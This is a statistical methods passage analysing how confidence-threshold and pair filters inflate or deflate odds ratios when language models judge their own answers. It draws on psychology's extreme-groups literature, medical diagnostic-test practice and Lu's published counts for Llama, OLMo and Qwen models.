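Lu's work on activations shows a similar tendency. Lu compared the self-judgement and correctness directions in 280 combinations of model, layer and transfer between subjects. The self-judgement direction had the higher AUC in 228 of them at τ = 0.5 and in 251 at τ = 0.8. Lu attributes this to the higher threshold removing more answers near the decision boundary, which generally strengthens the separation.

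### Extreme groups and inflated correlations

Extreme-groups studies in psychology inflate correlations for a similar reason. A correlation depends partly on how widely the scores are spread, and removing the middle increases that spread. If r is the correlation in the full sample and u is the standard deviation of the kept scores divided by that of all scores, the correlation in the kept sample is

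r after selection = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and a researcher keeps only the top and bottom quarters. The standard deviation of the kept scores is then 1.36 times that of the full set (u = 1.36), and a correlation of 0.30 rises to 0.39 (calculated from equations in Preacher and colleagues). The share of variance that the score explains rises from 9% to 16%. According to Preacher's later account, the inflation is greatest for correlations near 0.5 and shrinks as they approach 0 or 1.

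The formula goes back to Karl Pearson in 1903. Researchers mostly use it for the opposite problem, when a sample covers too narrow a range of scores and the correlation is too low. Preacher and colleagues say it can also correct a correlation from extreme groups, but they had seen no recent study use it that way. They also advise against comparing standardised effects from extreme groups with one another or combining them in a meta-analysis.

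The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that outcomes vary equally around the line at every rating. Correctness doesn't meet the second condition, because outcomes vary more at a rating of 0.5 than at 0.1 or 0.9, so the inflation can be larger than the formula predicts. For the perfectly calibrated model above, the correlation between rating and correctness rises from 0.58 to 0.81 at τ = 0.8, whereas the formula predicts 0.70.

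### Splitting a scale in two

Researchers who use a symmetric filter usually also replace the ratings with yes-or-no labels. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) shows that such a split lowers correlations when the middle is kept, whereas selecting extreme groups raises them. Splitting a normally distributed score at its average multiplies its correlation with another measure by about 0.80, so a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.32. Splitting both measures reduces it to 0.26.

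The split weakens the correlation because it gives different scores the same label, just as a cut at 0.5 gives different judgement probabilities the same label. The answer key mostly avoids this problem because an answer to a mathematics problem is usually either right or wrong.

The next table shows the effects of the two practices, separately and together, for two normally distributed measures with a true correlation of 0.30. The figures are calculated from the formulas in the two psychology papers.

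| Cases kept | Treatment of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | Original scores | 0.30 |
| All | Split into low and high | 0.24 |
| Top and bottom quarters | Original scores | 0.39 |
| Top and bottom quarters | Labelled low and high | 0.37 |

After filtering removes the middle scores, using labels instead of scores loses very little information, because the scores within each group are fairly similar. The result is still well above the true value.

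A higher correlation after such steps is poor evidence that the steps were justified. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 people from a population with a true correlation of 0.30 and split one measure at the median. The split lowers the correlation in the population, but by chance the correlation rose in 2,430 of the samples.

### The regression slope

Preacher and colleagues note that a regression slope in the original units stays unbiased after extreme-group selection, provided the relationship is linear. Here the slope is the increase in accuracy per unit of judgement probability. In the perfectly calibrated model, the slope is 1 for the full sample and at every threshold, while the odds ratio rises from 9 to 361.

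We can estimate the slope of accuracy against rating from Lu's counts by giving each answer the midpoint of its rating band, as in the earlier calibration estimates. For OLMo on films, the slope is 0.82 both with all answers and at τ = 0.8, so accuracy is about 8 percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in rating, with or without the filter. The odds ratio more than triples in this case. For Llama in mathematics, the slope is 0.49 without a filter and 0.48 at τ = 0.8, while the correlation rises from 0.29 to 0.35.

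In seven of the eight samples, the slope changes by less than 0.03. The exception is OLMo in mathematics, where the slope falls from 0.43 to 0.34. OLMo's accuracy there stops rising at ratings above about 0.7, so a straight line fits poorly and its slope depends on which ratings the researcher keeps.

A line with a stable slope may still fit the discarded middle ratings poorly. A straight line through the two ends of Llama's mathematics curve predicts that 50% of answers rated near 0.5 are correct. The actual figure for ratings between 0.4 and 0.6 is 61%, but someone with only the filtered sample couldn't discover this error.

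### Are weak ratings only noise?

A defender of the filter might argue that the filtered figure is closer to the truth. If ratings near 0.5 are mostly noise, forcing them into yes-or-no labels hides a real relationship, and removing them reveals it. According to MacCallum and colleagues, anyone who discards information in this way has to show either that the information is essentially error or that some benefit makes up for losing it.

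Lu's counts suggest that weak ratings carry some information about correctness. Among the answers that the filter discards at τ = 0.8, the odds of being correct are 1.2 to 2.4 times as high for endorsed answers as for rejected ones in seven of the eight samples (calculated from the counts). The three samples that lose about half their answers or more have odds ratios of 1.4 (Llama in mathematics), 1.9 (OLMo in mathematics) and 2.4 (OLMo on films), which are far enough above 1 that they are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker in the other five samples. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, the odds ratio is 0.8, so weak endorsements were correct slightly less often than weak rejections.

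Even an odds ratio close to 1 wouldn't prove that the ratings were noise. The perfectly calibrated model's ratings contain no noise, but the answers discarded at τ = 0.8 have an odds ratio of 3.4, compared with 81 for those kept. A rating of 0.55 from this model accurately reports uncertainty, and it looks like a poor judgement only because it is reduced to a yes-or-no label.

Even when ratings are noisy, filtering can't serve as a correction for the noise, because the amount it raises the correlation depends on where the researcher cuts. Suppose the correlation between a settled belief and some outcome is 0.30, and 80% of the variation in the measured scores reflects real differences in belief. The noise lowers the measured correlation to 0.27. Keeping only the top and bottom quarters of the scores raises it to 0.35, which is higher than the correlation without any noise, and a stricter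 cut would raise it further. (These figures use the selection formula above.)

The calibrated model's odds ratio also never levels off, but grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. This makes it hard to argue that filtering brings us closer to the true association, because we would have to explain why 81 is a better estimate than 32, and 361 better than either.

The filtered figure measures only how well a model's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones when the model is confident in either direction. That is useful to someone who plans to ignore every judgement with a certainty below 0.8. But for OLMo in mathematics, that plan leaves out 86% of the answers, so the odds ratio of 3.0 describes only the remaining 14%.

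### Inconclusive results in medical tests

Medical researchers face a similar choice when a test gives no clear result. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) tested whether heart scans could rule out serious coronary artery disease in candidates for heart-valve replacement. Of the 285 blood vessels examined, 78 could not be assessed on the scan.

| | Without the 78 vessels | With the 78 vessels |
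|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 87% | 66% |
| Positive results that were right | 56% | 27% |
| Negative results that were right | 95% | 95% |

The figures are consistent with counting every unreadable vessel as diseased. This would leave the negative results unchanged and add many healthy vessels to the positive ones. Leaving out just over a quarter of the vessels therefore made positive results look about twice as reliable.

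*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that excluding indeterminate results can leave "an unrepresentative spectrum of extremes". It recommends a six-cell table with separate rows for positive, indeterminate and negative results. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, discusses three ways of deciding which scores count as inconclusive. Two can produce high diagnostic certainty but may exclude large groups of patients.

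For Llama's mathematics answers at τ = 0.8, the six-cell table would be (calculated from Lu's counts):

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 654 | 294 |
| Uncertain | 1,971 | 1,377 |
| Rejected | 769 | 1,723 |

The radiology paper also recommends a rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts every indeterminate result as an error. An unclear scan of a diseased patient becomes a false negative, and an unclear scan of a healthy one becomes a false positive. Applied to Llama, the rule would add the 1,971 uncertain correct answers to the rejected group and the 1,377 uncertain wrong ones to the endorsed group. The odds ratio would then be 0.25, meaning that the answers Llama endorsed were less likely to be correct than those it rejected. The ratio is 5.0 if we leave the uncertain answers out and 2.8 if we count them as endorsed or rejected according to whether their ratings are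 above or below 0.5. The rule gives a worst case, which may be a sensible safeguard for patients but describes Llama's judgement poorly.

Leaving out unclear results doesn't always distort medical estimates so much. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed 26 studies of heart scans that Schuetz and colleagues had collected. The intention-to-diagnose approach gave lower estimates of accuracy than excluding the unreadable scans did, but a statistical model that accounted for the missing results gave estimates close to those from exclusion.

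That finding supports the symmetric filter less than it may seem to. A researcher can only estimate what an unreadable scan would have shown, but a judgement probability of 0.55 is already a result, and the researcher can use the answer key to check how often answers with that rating are correct. The filter also removes answers because the model's verdict on them is weak, so there is no reason to expect the remaining verdicts to represent the discarded ones.

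A judgement that the software failed to record is a closer parallel to an unreadable scan. The review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (2023) reports a proposal by Shinkins and colleagues to separate valid inconclusive results from invalid ones. Valid results go in the six-cell table, and invalid results and missing values go in a separate one. Under that scheme, a real rating of 0.55 would count as uncertain, and Lu's default of 0.5 for unread verdicts would count as missing.

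## What changes when the filter acts on pairs of answers?

The counts in the last three sections come from a row filter, which checks each answer separately. Lu's main analysis instead used a pair filter, which keeps the correct and the wrong answer to a question only if both ratings pass the 0.7 threshold.

The two filters can give quite different results from the same judgements at the same threshold. For Llama in mathematics, the odds ratio is 2.25 with the pair filter and 4.01 with the row filter. It is 2.77 with no filter at all, so the two filters move it in opposite directions. (All odds ratios for Lu's samples in this section are calculated from the published counts.)

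### How many pairs survive?

A pair is eligible if the model gave at least one correct and one wrong usable answer to the question. The table shows how many eligible pairs Lu found and how many passed the confidence filter.

| Model and subject | Questions asked | Eligible pairs | Pairs kept at τ = 0.7 | Share of eligible pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, films | 17,856 | 1,766 | 1,660 | 94.0% |
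| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 5,549 | 2,605 | 2,370 | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 5,549 | 2,703 | 2,307 | 85.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 17,856 | 1,101 | 912 | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 17,856 | 3,682 | 2,780 | 75.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, films | 17,856 | 1,093 | 508 | 46.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5,549 | 3,394 | 1,539 | 45.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 5,549 | 1,584 | 362 | 22.9% |

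A smaller share of pairs than of single answers survives because both answers in a pair must pass the filter. In Llama's mathematics sample, 60.7% of the correct answers and 73.9% of the wrong ones pass individually. If the two answers in a pair passed independently, 44.9% of pairs would survive, almost exactly the observed share.

For OLMo in mathematics, both judgements are confident in 362 pairs, only one is confident in 633, and neither is confident in 589. The pair filter therefore discards 633 confident judgements because the other judgement in the pair is uncertain. These are nearly half of the 1,357 judgements that the row filter keeps (all figures calculated from Lu's counts).

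In return, exactly half of the remaining answers are correct, so the balance between correct and wrong answers doesn't shift as it does with a row filter. Keeping pairs together also helps with work on activations, because anything the two answers to a question share, such as its topic, cancels out in the direction that Lu fitted without judgement labels. With a row filter, some questions would contribute only a correct answer or only a wrong one, so differences between questions could affect the result.

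Lu's check of other thresholds therefore uses a different sample from the main analysis, but this made little difference to the main finding. With the pair filter at τ = 0.7, the self-judgement direction had a higher AUC than the correctness direction in 255 of 280 combinations of model, layer and transfer. With the row filter, it had a higher AUC in 252.

The random draw of answers could also affect which pairs the filter keeps. Lu drew a second set of answers for Qwen2.5-7B, which changed at least one answer in 90.3% of the mathematics pairs. The filter kept 2,289 pairs, compared with 2,307 the first time. Lu didn't repeat the draw for Llama or OLMo, whose samples depend much more on the filter.

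### The answers that only the row filter keeps

Every answer that passes the pair filter also passes the row filter. Subtracting the pair-filter count from the row-filter count in each cell therefore leaves the confident answers with an uncertain partner. The last two columns describe these answers.

| Model and subject | Odds ratio, no filter | Odds ratio, pair filter | Odds ratio, row filter | Share of row-filter answers with an uncertain partner | Odds ratio among them |
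|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 2.04 | 1.58 | 2.94 | 47% | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 2.77 | 2.25 | 4.01 | 33% | 17.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B, films | 6.44 | 9.53 | 13.62 | 31% | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 3.53 | 4.25 | 4.29 | 13% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 6.46 | 7.88 | 7.63 | 9% | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 3.95 | 4.36 | 4.36 | 8% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 6.12 | 6.85 | 7.09 | 5% | 16.3 |
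| Qwen2.5-14B, films | 4.01 | 3.98 | 4.08 | 3% | 10.2 |

The two filters give similar odds ratios in five of the eight samples, where the pair filter discards few confident answers. The odds ratios differ in the other three samples, OLMo in both subjects and Llama in mathematics, where the pair filter discards about a third or more of the confident answers.

In Llama's mathematics sample, 1,491 confident answers have an uncertain partner: 340 in cell A (correct, endorsed), 181 in B (correct, rejected), 93 in C (wrong, endorsed) and 877 in D (wrong, rejected). The verdict matches the answer key for 82% of these answers, compared with 59% of the answers that the pair filter keeps.

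These verdicts are so accurate partly because the model rated the two answers in each pair differently. The correct answer has the higher rating if it is in the middle band and the wrong one is rated 0.3 or lower, or if it is rated 0.7 or higher and the wrong one is in the middle band. Llama therefore rated the correct answer higher in the 1,217 pairs in cells A and D, and the wrong answer higher in the 274 pairs in cells B and C.

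Llama gave both answers the same verdict in 1,207 of the 1,539 pairs that survive, endorsing both in 325 and rejecting both in 882. Each of these 1,207 pairs adds one verdict that matches the key and one that doesn't. On their own, they would have an odds ratio of 1, because A would equal C and B would equal D. The pair filter lowers Llama's odds ratio because it keeps these pairs and discards many answers whose verdicts were accurate.

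The pair filter also changes accuracy at a given rating, which a row filter can't do. In mathematics, Llama's accuracy was 66.4% at ratings between 0.7 and 0.8, and higher at ratings above 0.8. Among endorsed answers that pass the pair filter, accuracy is 63.5%, so it must have fallen in at least one of these bands. The share of rejected answers that are correct rises from 34.7% with the row filter to 43.7% with the pair filter.

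### Comparing two answers to the same question

The odds ratios so far are pooled, meaning that each answer is counted separately, regardless of which pair it belongs to. Lu also reports how often each combination of verdicts occurred within a pair. The matched ratio in the next table, calculated from those counts, is the number of pairs in which the model endorsed only the correct answer divided by the number in which it endorsed only the wrong one.

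| Model and subject | Both endorsed | Only correct endorsed | Only wrong endorsed | Both rejected | Matched ratio | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1,656 | 483 | 63 | 105 | 7.67 | 4.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 325 | 444 | 45 | 98 | 9.87 | 7.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 325 | 299 | 33 | 882 | 9.06 | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 185 | 742 | 108 | 1,745 | 6.87 | 4.25 |
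| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 179 | 877 | 70 | 1,244 | 12.53 | 6.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, films | 85 | 385 | 65 | 1,125 | 5.92 | 3.98 |
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 214 | 44 | 7 | 97 | 6.29 | 1.58 |
| OLMo-3-7B, films | 116 | 259 | 0 | 133 | undefined | 9.53 |

The matched ratio is higher than the pooled one wherever both exist. For Llama in mathematics it is 9.1, about four times as high.

Medical researchers use the same calculation when they match each patient with a similar healthy person and ask whether the patients were more often exposed to some risk. Here the correct answer corresponds to the patient, the wrong answer to the healthy person, and endorsement to exposure. According to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, an explanation of a set of reporting guidelines, ignoring the matching usually moves the odds ratio towards 1.

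*Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* sets out the standard model for such data, and this model shows where the matched ratio comes from. In Lu's setting, it would be

log odds that an answer is correct = α + β × (1 if endorsed, 0 if rejected)

where α differs from question to question and β is the same for all of them. Each pair contains exactly one correct answer. If the model endorsed one answer and rejected the other, the odds that the endorsed one is correct are e^β to 1, and α has dropped out. If both verdicts are the same, each answer has a 50% chance of being the correct one, whatever β is. Only pairs with opposite verdicts can therefore tell us about β, and the matched ratio estimates e^β.

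An invented example shows why pooling gives a lower odds ratio. A model answers questions about 100 well-known films and 100 obscure ones, and we take one correct and one wrong answer to each. For well-known films, it endorses 90% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. For obscure films, it endorses 50% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The odds ratio is 9 in each group. Pooling the groups gives 140 answers in cell A, 60 in B, 60 in C and 140 in D, for an odds ratio of 5.4.

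Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* explains that an odds ratio can change when an analysis accounts for another variable that predicts the outcome, even if that variable isn't a confounder. In the example, the type of film predicts endorsement, but the balance of correct and wrong answers is the same in both groups. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, notes that the risk ratio, which compares probabilities instead of odds, doesn't have this property.

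The difference between the endorsement rates for correct and wrong answers is the same whether the answers are pooled or matched in pairs. In its mathematics pairs, Llama endorses 624 of the 1,539 correct answers and 358 of the 1,539 wrong ones, a difference of 266. It endorses only the correct answer in 299 pairs and only the wrong one in 33, which also gives a difference of 266. Both methods therefore put the difference in rates at about 17 percentage points.

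The matched and pooled ratios diverge more when the verdicts within a pair are more closely related. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* describes a similar effect in medicine: the more strongly the matching variable is related to exposure, the further the odds ratio moves towards 1. On mathematics questions, Llama endorsed the wrong answer 52% of the time when it also endorsed the correct one, but 4% of the time when it rejected the correct one. For Qwen2.5-7B on films, the figures are 42% and 31%, so the verdicts are much less closely related, and the matched ratio is only slightly higher than the pooled one.

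The pooled figure means that an answer picked at random from Llama's sample has 2.25 times the odds of being correct if Llama endorsed it rather than rejected it. The matched figure of 9.1 applies to pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question where Llama confidently endorsed one and rejected the other. In these pairs, the endorsed answer is right about 90% of the time. But only 332 of the 1,539 pairs have opposite verdicts, so the verdicts don't help us choose in the other 78%.

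The confidence filter also affects the matched ratio. Opposite verdicts at τ = 0.7 require ratings at least 0.4 apart, and a large gap probably indicates the correct answer more reliably than a small one. In Llama's pairs with one confident and one uncertain judgement, the correct answer had the higher rating 1,217 times and the wrong one 274 times, a ratio of 4.4. We can't calculate the unfiltered matched ratio because Lu gives the verdict combinations only for the filtered pairs.

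Pairs with matching verdicts are still useful for studying activations, because the verdicts can't explain a difference in activations within the pair. Lu used all the pairs to re-estimate the two directions from differences between answers to the same question. The correctness direction still ranked the conflict answers in the wrong order in all eight transfers between subjects, with AUCs from 0.148 to 0.443. Fixed differences between questions therefore don't seem to explain the main result.

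### Requiring both a correct and a wrong answer

Lu keeps only questions that a model answers correctly at least once and wrongly at least once. This requirement removes more questions than the confidence filter does in all eight samples. It leaves 61% of the mathematics questions for Llama and 29% for OLMo, and between 6% and 21% of the film questions, depending on the model (calculated from Lu's counts).

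The requirement can have a large effect on the odds ratio even without a confidence filter. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones right 5% of the time. It rates every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. These ratings are perfectly calibrated, but they can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

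If the two kinds of question are equally common, the pooled odds ratio for this model is 361. If we instead draw one correct and one wrong answer to each question, as Lu did, the odds ratio falls to 1, because the model gives both answers to every easy question the same high rating and both answers to every hard one the same low rating. The calibration error rises from zero to 0.45, because half the answers at each rating are now correct. A symmetric filter at 0.7 would change none of these figures, because every rating is extreme enough to pass it.

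Differences between questions can make ratings in an ordinary sample look more informative than they are about any one question. In a sample with one correct and one wrong answer to each question, these differences instead make ratings look less informative, because they move the pooled odds ratio towards 1.

Kim and Kang found a sign of the first effect in the numerical confidence that models state. Models gave their own correct answers an average confidence of 0.913 and their own wrong answers 0.813, but these answers came from different questions. When the researchers showed the models a correct reference answer and another model's wrong answer to the same question, the difference in confidence was only 0.022 to 0.076, depending on the question set. The comparison isn't exact, because in the second test the models hadn't written the answers themselves.

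Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured the effect of the mixed-answer requirement on its own. They measured confidence by how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities were while it wrote an answer, rather than by self-judgement. Five models answered competition mathematics and science questions many times. The researchers' preferred measure had an AUC of 0.615 for telling right from wrong answers to the same question. They also calculated how often, out of two questions, the one a model got right more often had the higher average confidence, which was 0.740 for all questions.

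The researchers then kept only questions with both correct and wrong answers, which left 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question. The figure for comparing questions fell to 0.666, while the AUC for comparing answers to the same question stayed at 0.615, since it had never included the dropped questions. The confidence interval for the difference now included zero, so confidence no longer seemed clearly better at comparing questions.

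Lu's counts can't show how large this effect was for self-judgements, because the models judged only the answers in eligible pairs. If Llama endorses most answers to questions it always gets right and rejects most answers to questions it always gets wrong, adding those answers would raise its pooled odds ratio above 2.77, the figure for all eligible pairs. They would not change the matched ratio, which uses only pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

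## How many answers must each cell hold?

The precision of an odds ratio depends mainly on the number of answers in the smallest of the four cells, not on the total. If one cell holds only a few dozen answers, the odds ratio can be imprecise even when the filter leaves thousands overall.

The standard error measures this precision. It is roughly how far an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new questions. For an odds ratio, statisticians calculate it on the logarithm:

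standard error of the log odds ratio = √(1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the log odds ratio, and exponentiating both ends converts them to odds ratios. Over many repetitions of a study, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true value. The standard errors and intervals for odds ratios below were calculated from Lu's published counts.

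### Why the smallest cell matters most

At τ = 0.8, the filter keeps 4,751 of Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics answers: 2,371 in cell A (correct, endorsed), 164 in B (correct, rejected), 1,659 in C (wrong, endorsed) and 557 in D (wrong, rejected). The standard error is

√(0.0004 + 0.0061 + 0.0006 + 0.0018) = 0.094

Cell B holds 3% of the answers but contributes 68% of the sum. Doubling cell B would take another 164 answers and reduce the standard error by 19%, whereas doubling cell A would take another 2,371 and reduce it by about 1%. OLMo's unfiltered film sample has fewer than half as many answers in total (2,186) but almost the same standard error, because its smallest cell holds 308.

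For OLMo in mathematics, the odds ratio is 2.0 (interval 1.8 to 2.4) for all 3,168 answers and 3.0 (interval 2.0 to 4.5) for the 445 answers left at τ = 0.8. To see whether confident verdicts are more informative, we can compare the 445 kept answers with the 2,723 discarded ones, whose odds ratio is 1.9. The difference on the log scale is 2.1 standard errors, which is only modest evidence that they are. Comparing the two intervals above doesn't answer this question, because the smaller sample is part of the larger one.

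### Answers to the same question

The formula treats every answer as independent, but Lu's answers come in pairs that share a question. Treating related answers as independent often makes the interval too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared simple standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error of the average score was 1.34, while the simple one was 0.44.

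The design effect is a rough guide to how much information related answers provide. If each group has m answers and the correlation within groups is ρ, the variance of an average is larger by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applied this to a test that turns each school mathematics problem into many versions. The correlation between versions was about 0.74. By the formula, 100 problems made from 10 originals give about as much information as 13 independent ones. A researcher who filled a small cell by judging more attempts at the same few questions could likewise have fewer independent answers than the cell's total.

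In Lu's pairs, however, the shared question can make the odds ratio more precise. The ratio compares correct answers with wrong ones, and each question supplies one of each. If a model tends to endorse both answers to some questions and reject both answers to others, these differences between questions partly cancel. For the same reason, Miller recommends paired comparisons when two models answer the same questions. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between equally variable scores halves the variance of the difference.

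We can measure this effect in the pair-filtered samples because Lu reports the combinations of verdicts. For Llama in mathematics, the pooled odds ratio is 2.25. Its interval is 1.9–2.6 if we treat the answers as independent and 2.0–2.5 if we allow for the pairing. For OLMo in mathematics, allowing for the pairing narrows the interval from 1.2–2.2 to 1.3–1.9.

Lu gives no verdict combinations for the row-filtered samples, so we can't correct those intervals. They are probably too wide, at least where most answers are still paired. Grouping by question may also miss connections between questions, for example those about the same film.

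### Does a larger effect make up for the lost answers?

Filtering raises the odds ratio in all of Lu's samples, and a larger effect is easier to detect. To see whether this makes up for the lost answers, we can divide the log odds ratio by its standard error. The result is the number of standard errors between the estimate and no association.

| Model and subject | Smallest cell, τ = 0.5 | Smallest cell, τ = 0.8 | Log odds ratio / standard error, τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 |
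|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 316 | 232 | 25.2 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 527 | 295 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 909 | 294 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, films | 308 | 67 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 199 | 144 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 244 | 164 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, films | 170 | 139 | 14.5 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
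| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 431 | 62 | 9.4 | 9.3 | 5.4 |

In most samples, raising τ increases the log odds ratio and its standard error by roughly the same proportion. For Llama in mathematics, both grow by nearly 60% between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.8. For OLMo in mathematics, the log odds ratio grows by 54%, but its standard error becomes 2.7 times as large.

The perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread ratings shows the same trade-off. With 1,000 answers before filtering, mild filtering improves the figure slightly, from 15.0 at τ = 0.5 to 15.7 at 0.6, but stricter filtering lowers it to 13.2 at 0.8 and 9.1 at 0.9.

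The results of Lu's tests on activations also persisted as the sample shrank. Of the 280 combinations of model, layer and transfer between subjects, 178 had an interval for the AUC difference entirely above zero at τ = 0.5, and 205 did at τ = 0.8. However, neighbouring layers give similar results, so the 280 combinations amount to far fewer independent tests.

### Feldt's 27% rule

Feldt (1961) gave a mathematical argument for the 27% rule of thumb mentioned earlier. Fowler's *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed* (1992) describes the extreme groups design as a two-stage procedure in which everyone gets a cheap measurement and the extremes get an expensive one.

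Making the extreme groups larger makes their averages more precise but brings them closer together. According to Preacher and colleagues, Feldt showed that, if scores are normally distributed, the chance of detecting a real relationship is highest with about 25% to 27% of the population in each group. The next table compares four designs when the relationship is weak. The last column gives the expected test statistic, calculated from the normal distribution, as a share of its value when everyone has both measurements.

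| Who gets the expensive measurement | Treatment of cheap scores | Relative strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Original scores | 1.00 |
| Top and bottom 27% | Labelled high and low | 0.90 |
| Everyone | Split at the average | 0.80 |
| A random 54% | Original scores | 0.73 |

Selecting the extremes avoids 46% of the expensive measurements and loses only a tenth of the strength. A random sample would have to include 81% of people to do as well. This fits Feldt's advice, as Preacher and colleagues report it, to use an ordinary correlation if a study can keep more than about 80% of the sample.

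Filtering saves no grading in Lu's data, because Lu graded the answers before pairing them. It would be more useful if experts had to grade long answers by hand, since a researcher could collect the self-judgements first and pay experts to grade only the answers with self-judgements at the two ends of the scale.

The table also shows why mild filtering sometimes helps even when the grades already exist. Splitting everyone into two groups reduces the strength to 0.80, and dropping the middle recovers part of that loss. But keeping the original scores avoids the loss. For Llama in mathematics, the correlation between rating and correctness is about 24 standard errors from zero when we use all the answers and the midpoints of the rating bands. With yes-or-no labels, the figure is never above 20.4. For OLMo in mathematics, the corresponding figures are 10.4 and 10.1.

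A confidence threshold may not keep the share of answers that Feldt recommended. At τ = 0.7, OLMo's endorsed and rejected groups contain 26% and 17% of its mathematics answers. At 0.8, they contain 5% and 9%, far below the recommended share. In Fowler's simulations, the best share was about the same for every distribution tested except a very flat one. For evenly spread ratings, the same reasoning suggests keeping a third of them from each end, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.67.

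### Four correct answers and 857 wrong ones

Small cells also limit measures other than the odds ratio. In Lu's MMLU test with the letters X and Y, Llama and OLMo confidently rejected very few correct answers. The table gives the difference between the self-judgement and correctness AUCs, with its 95% interval, and includes one Qwen2.5-14B result for comparison.

| Model and source of directions | Correct, rejected | Wrong, endorsed | AUC difference | After adjustment |
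|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 13 | 454 | 0.305 (−0.015 to 0.577) | 0.378 (0.089 to 0.628) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, films | 13 | 454 | 0.322 (−0.036 to 0.633) | 0.481 (0.169 to 0.763) |
| OLMo-3-7B, mathematics | 4 | 857 | 0.602 (−0.100 to 0.963) | 0.671 (0.249 to 0.976) |
| OLMo-3-7B, films | 4 | 857 | 0.513 (−0.178 to 0.895) | 0.584 (0.185 to 0.894) |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics | 135 | 140 | 0.231 (0.135 to 0.336) | 0.257 (0.167 to 0.348) |

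All four unadjusted intervals for Llama and OLMo include zero, even though their estimates are larger than Qwen's. Qwen's interval is only a fifth as wide as OLMo's, although its set has less than a third as many answers.

OLMo has only four correct answers, so each of its AUCs is an average of four numbers, one from comparing each correct answer with all the wrong ones. A single correct answer can move an AUC by up to 0.25, and the difference between the two AUCs by up to 0.5. The 857 wrong answers provide less information than 857 independent answers would, because they come from at most 369 questions.

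The last column shows the results after Lu adjusted for the answer option's probability and length in tokens. None of these intervals includes zero. The adjustment may remove some noise, but it adds no correct answers to the comparison, so OLMo's adjusted results still depend on the same four correct answers.

### When a cell is empty

If B or C is zero, the odds ratio has a zero in its denominator and its standard error is undefined. The matched ratio for OLMo's film pairs has this problem because OLMo endorsed only the correct answer in 259 pairs and only the wrong answer in none.

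A common fix is to add a small number to each count, usually 0.5. Exact methods calculate probabilities directly from the counts, without a normal approximation. A Bayesian method starts with a range of plausible values and updates it with the data. For OLMo's film pairs, these methods give (calculated from Lu's counts):

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 to both counts | 519 | 32 to 8,300 |
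| Exact method | No finite estimate | 70 upwards, with no upper limit |
| Bayesian method, uniform starting range | 375 (median) | 70 to 10,300 |

Adding 1 instead of 0.5 would halve the first estimate to 260. The data show that the ratio is large, but the estimate depends almost entirely on the method.

The ratio also depends on how individual answers were graded. If OLMo had endorsed only the wrong answer in one more pair, the ratio would be 259. Some film questions had more than one listed actor, so the grading could have marked an acceptable answer wrong. These questions supplied 14 of OLMo's 1,016 film answers. Excluding them barely changed Lu's results on activations, but a ratio based on a zero count is much more sensitive to a few answers.

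Methods can disagree even when no cell is empty. Suppose cells A to D hold 10, 1, 5 and 6 answers. The odds ratio is 12, and the usual formula gives an interval of 1.1 to 129, which excludes 1. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.063, so its 95% interval includes 1.

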